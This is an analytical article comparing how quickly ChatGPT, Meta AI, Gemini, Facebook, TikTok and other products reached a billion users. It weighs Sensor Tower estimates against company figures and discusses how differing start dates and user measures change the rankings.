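Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) calls ChatGPT the fastest mobile app to reach one billion monthly active users. It says the app reached that number in May 2026, after "just three years". Varghese lists Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube among the slower apps. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users Faster Than Any App in History* cites Sensor Tower's estimate that Maps, Chrome, YouTube, Messenger and TikTok each took five to eight years.

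The three years run from the release of the phone app. ProPakistani's *ChatGPT Becomes Fastest App to Hit One Billion Active Users* (2026) dates the iPhone version to May 2023 and the Android version to July. TechSpot counts three and a half years from the website's launch in November 2022. Counting from the app's release favors ChatGPT slightly, because the website already had well over 100 million monthly visitors who might want an app. But Google Maps also had a website years before it had a phone app. TechSpot names Maps as the previous record holder, at about five years, so ChatGPT was faster from either date.

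The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it* notes that the estimate counts only app users, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT only in a browser or through other companies' products.

Including browser users may not add much to ChatGPT's total. The News in Data cites another Sensor Tower estimate for May, of about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude. Claude's app had only about 56 million, so these larger figures almost certainly include website users. Sensor Tower publishes such a measure, "True Audience", which counts each person once across app and web. If the 1.1 billion is that measure, roughly 100 million people used ChatGPT only on the web, though with rounding the number could be from almost none to 150 million.

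Sensor Tower's count of app users could pass a billion in May, before OpenAI's count did in August, because Sensor Tower counted monthly users and OpenAI counted weekly users. For example, if a billion people opened the app during May, only 800 million might do so in any one week. If another 150 million used only the website that week, the weekly total would be 950 million, even though it included website users as well as app users.

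Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) stresses that Sensor Tower's estimates come from a panel of consumers. These estimates can differ a lot from company figures. In May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million.

If Sensor Tower undercounted ChatGPT by the same proportion, ChatGPT had about 1.5 billion monthly users that month and had passed a billion well before. That would make the weekly figure easier to believe. ChatGPT had roughly 950 million weekly users in May, which is 86% of 1.1 billion monthly users but 63% of 1.5 billion, closer to the 57% share in 2024. This correction is only a guess, though, because Google may count more kinds of use than Sensor Tower can see.

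### Launch to a billion

The table mixes outside estimates with company figures. Several products appear more than once because the answer depends on which start date is used. The first row for Facebook uses the company's announcements, discussed below.

| Product | Start date | Months to a billion | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | Monthly users, company figure | The News in Data |
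| ChatGPT app | May 2023, iPhone app | about 36 | Monthly app users, outside estimate | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini | March 2023, as Bard | about 41 | Monthly users, company figure | The News in Data |
| ChatGPT app | November 2022, website | about 42 | Monthly app users, outside estimate | TechSpot |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 44 | Weekly users, company figure | The News in Data |
| TikTok | September 2017, outside China | 49 | Monthly users, company figure | The News in Data |
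| Google Maps | Launch, date not given | about 60 | Monthly app users, outside estimate | TechSpot |
| Facebook | September 2006, open to everyone | just under 72 | Monthly users, company figure | Company dates |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | Monthly users, company figure | The News in Data |
| Facebook | February 2004, Harvard only | 103 | Monthly users, company figure | The News in Data |

TikTok's 49 months is shorter than Sensor Tower's range of five to eight years. That figure is based on TikTok's own announcement in 2021, and it would make TikTok, not Google Maps, the previous record holder. TikTok's total also includes the users it gained by absorbing the app Musical.ly in 2018.

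ChatGPT's lead over TikTok doesn't depend on Sensor Tower's figures. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, so it must have reached a billion monthly users by then. ChatGPT was five months younger in August 2026 than TikTok was at the same milestone.

### Facebook: six years or eight and a half?

Facebook reached one billion monthly active users at 12:45 p.m. Pacific time on 14 September 2012, according to its fact sheet *One billion* (2012). In the public announcement on 4 October, *One Billion People on Facebook*, Zuckerberg (2012) also described people using the site "actively each month".

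Facebook opened on 4 February 2004, for Harvard students only. It reached a billion users eight years, seven months and ten days later, which is the longer figure.

The AFP story carried by CTV News says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users "after launching its social network". That is wrong counting from the launch, but it fits 26 September 2006, when Facebook (2006) announced that anyone with a valid email address could join. Before that, people needed an address from a supported university, school, company or other organisation. Facebook reached a billion users twelve days before the sixth anniversary of that announcement.

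Six years is the fairer comparison for access, because anyone in a supported country could use ChatGPT from its first day. Facebook already had perhaps 10 million active users when it opened to the public in September 2006. The Associated Press (2012) lists 5.5 million at the end of 2005 and 12 million a year later. ChatGPT probably passed 10 million users within its first month, so Facebook's head start was equivalent to only a few weeks of ChatGPT's growth.

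The same list shows where Facebook lost time.

| Stage | Facebook, from 2004 | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to 100 million | 54 months | 11 months | 43 months |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 49 months | 33 months | 16 months |
| Total | 103 months | 44 months | 59 months |

Nearly three quarters of the difference between ChatGPT's and Facebook's time to a billion users came from how long each took to reach its first 100 million. Facebook took 54 months to reach that number, and it was closed to the general public for 32 of them. ChatGPT also grew faster from 100 million to a billion, even though its figures were for weekly users, a stricter measure than Facebook's monthly users.

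### A bigger internet and a product that works alone

Many more people were online when ChatGPT reached a billion users in 2026 than when Facebook did in 2012. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that about 2.5 billion people used the internet in 2012 and about 6 billion in 2025. Facebook's billion users were therefore equal to around 40% of everyone online, and ChatGPT's to around 17%.

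Facebook had reached 17% of internet users by September 2009, when it had 300 million users and about 1.75 billion people were online. That was 67 months after it launched at Harvard, but 36 months after it opened to everyone. ChatGPT took between 30 and 42 months to reach a billion monthly users. The low end assumes that weekly users were still 57% of monthly users in spring 2025, and the high end is based on Sensor Tower's date. Facebook's 36 months falls within that range, so it is unclear which product reached a comparable share of internet users faster after opening to the public.

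AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* plotted several services' users as a share of people with internet access and found that newer ones still tended to start faster, so the internet's growth doesn't fully explain the difference. People may have become quicker to try new services, or news of them may travel faster.

ChatGPT also had an easier start than a social network such as Facebook, because it was useful even to someone who knew no other users. Once a social network has grown, people join because their friends are there and find it harder to leave, an advantage ChatGPT has to a lesser degree. OpenAI also had to pay for computing each time someone asked a question, and in the first months it turned people away when its servers were full.

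ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in 44 months, while Facebook took 103 months to reach a billion monthly users. A weekly count is stricter, so the different measures understate ChatGPT's relative speed. But OpenAI's published method can count one person several times if they use ChatGPT without logging in, which could overstate it. Facebook users need an account, though some people have more than one.

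### Meta AI and Gemini

Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and hasn't given a total since. The assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used, so Meta didn't have to persuade them to install a new app.

The claim that Meta AI had a billion monthly users by May 2025 is plausible. It had more than 400 million in August 2024, so it needed to add about 67 million a month, a small fraction of the people using Meta's apps. But its users came back less often than ChatGPT's. If 46% of them used it in a given week, as in August 2024, Meta AI had about 460 million weekly users, while ChatGPT had nearly 600 million by the end of May 2025.

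Few of Meta's billion can have been using the separate Meta AI app. TechSpot reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Meta AI's monthly users rose by 973% in the year to spring 2026. Such a rise from a billion would give 10.7 billion users, more than the world's population, so Sensor Tower must have been counting a much smaller group, presumably users of the separate app. That app still had fewer users than ChatGPT's billion after the rise, so a year earlier it had fewer than 93 million, less than a tenth of Meta's total.

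The rest used Meta's assistant inside another app. Some looked for it deliberately, while others may have been searching for a friend's chat and got an AI answer. Meta hasn't published how many users were in each group, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the billion chose to use a chatbot.

Gemini's pace was closer to ChatGPT's. By Google's count, Gemini reached a billion monthly users in about August 2026, 41 months after launch, while ChatGPT took at most 42 months. Huang credits part of Gemini's growth to its integration with Android phones and Google's other services. By Sensor Tower's lower estimate, Gemini was more than 300 million users short of a billion when ChatGPT's app reached that mark, so which product got there faster depends on whose numbers one uses.

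### Fast starts that faded

Threads, Meta's app for short public posts, started much faster than ChatGPT. Zuckerberg said it had 100 million sign-ups within five days of its July 2023 launch, while ChatGPT took about two months to reach an estimated 100 million monthly users. But growth then slowed, and two years after the launch Meta was reporting 400 million monthly users for Threads.

Threads drew its first members from Instagram, whose users could join with their existing accounts. Because signing up was almost effortless, the early total was a poor measure of how many people wanted another place to post. Many people probably joined out of curiosity.

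AI Impacts found that Pokémon GO, the 2016 phone game, also spread substantially faster than ChatGPT in its early days, but it never came near a billion monthly players. According to The News in Data, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same point for roughly the first 30 months after launch, but it took longer to reach a billion. Twitter's reported monthly users peaked at about 336 million in 2018, nearly twelve years after its launch.

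### Which "fastest" claim holds?

Sensor Tower's wording, "fastest mobile app", holds for monthly users of apps that people choose to install. It doesn't extend to "fastest product" or "fastest AI assistant", because Meta AI reached a billion in less than half the time by Meta's count. Someone who excludes assistants built into apps like WhatsApp can still call ChatGPT the fastest, as long as they state the exclusion.

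The claim that ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than the social networks is safer if it refers to weekly users. The networks didn't publish when they reached a billion weekly users, but they can't have done so before reaching a billion monthly users. TikTok, the fastest of them, therefore took at least 49 months, compared with ChatGPT's 44. Meta AI could still beat ChatGPT's time, since it won't be 44 months old until May 2027, but Meta doesn't regularly publish its number of weekly users.
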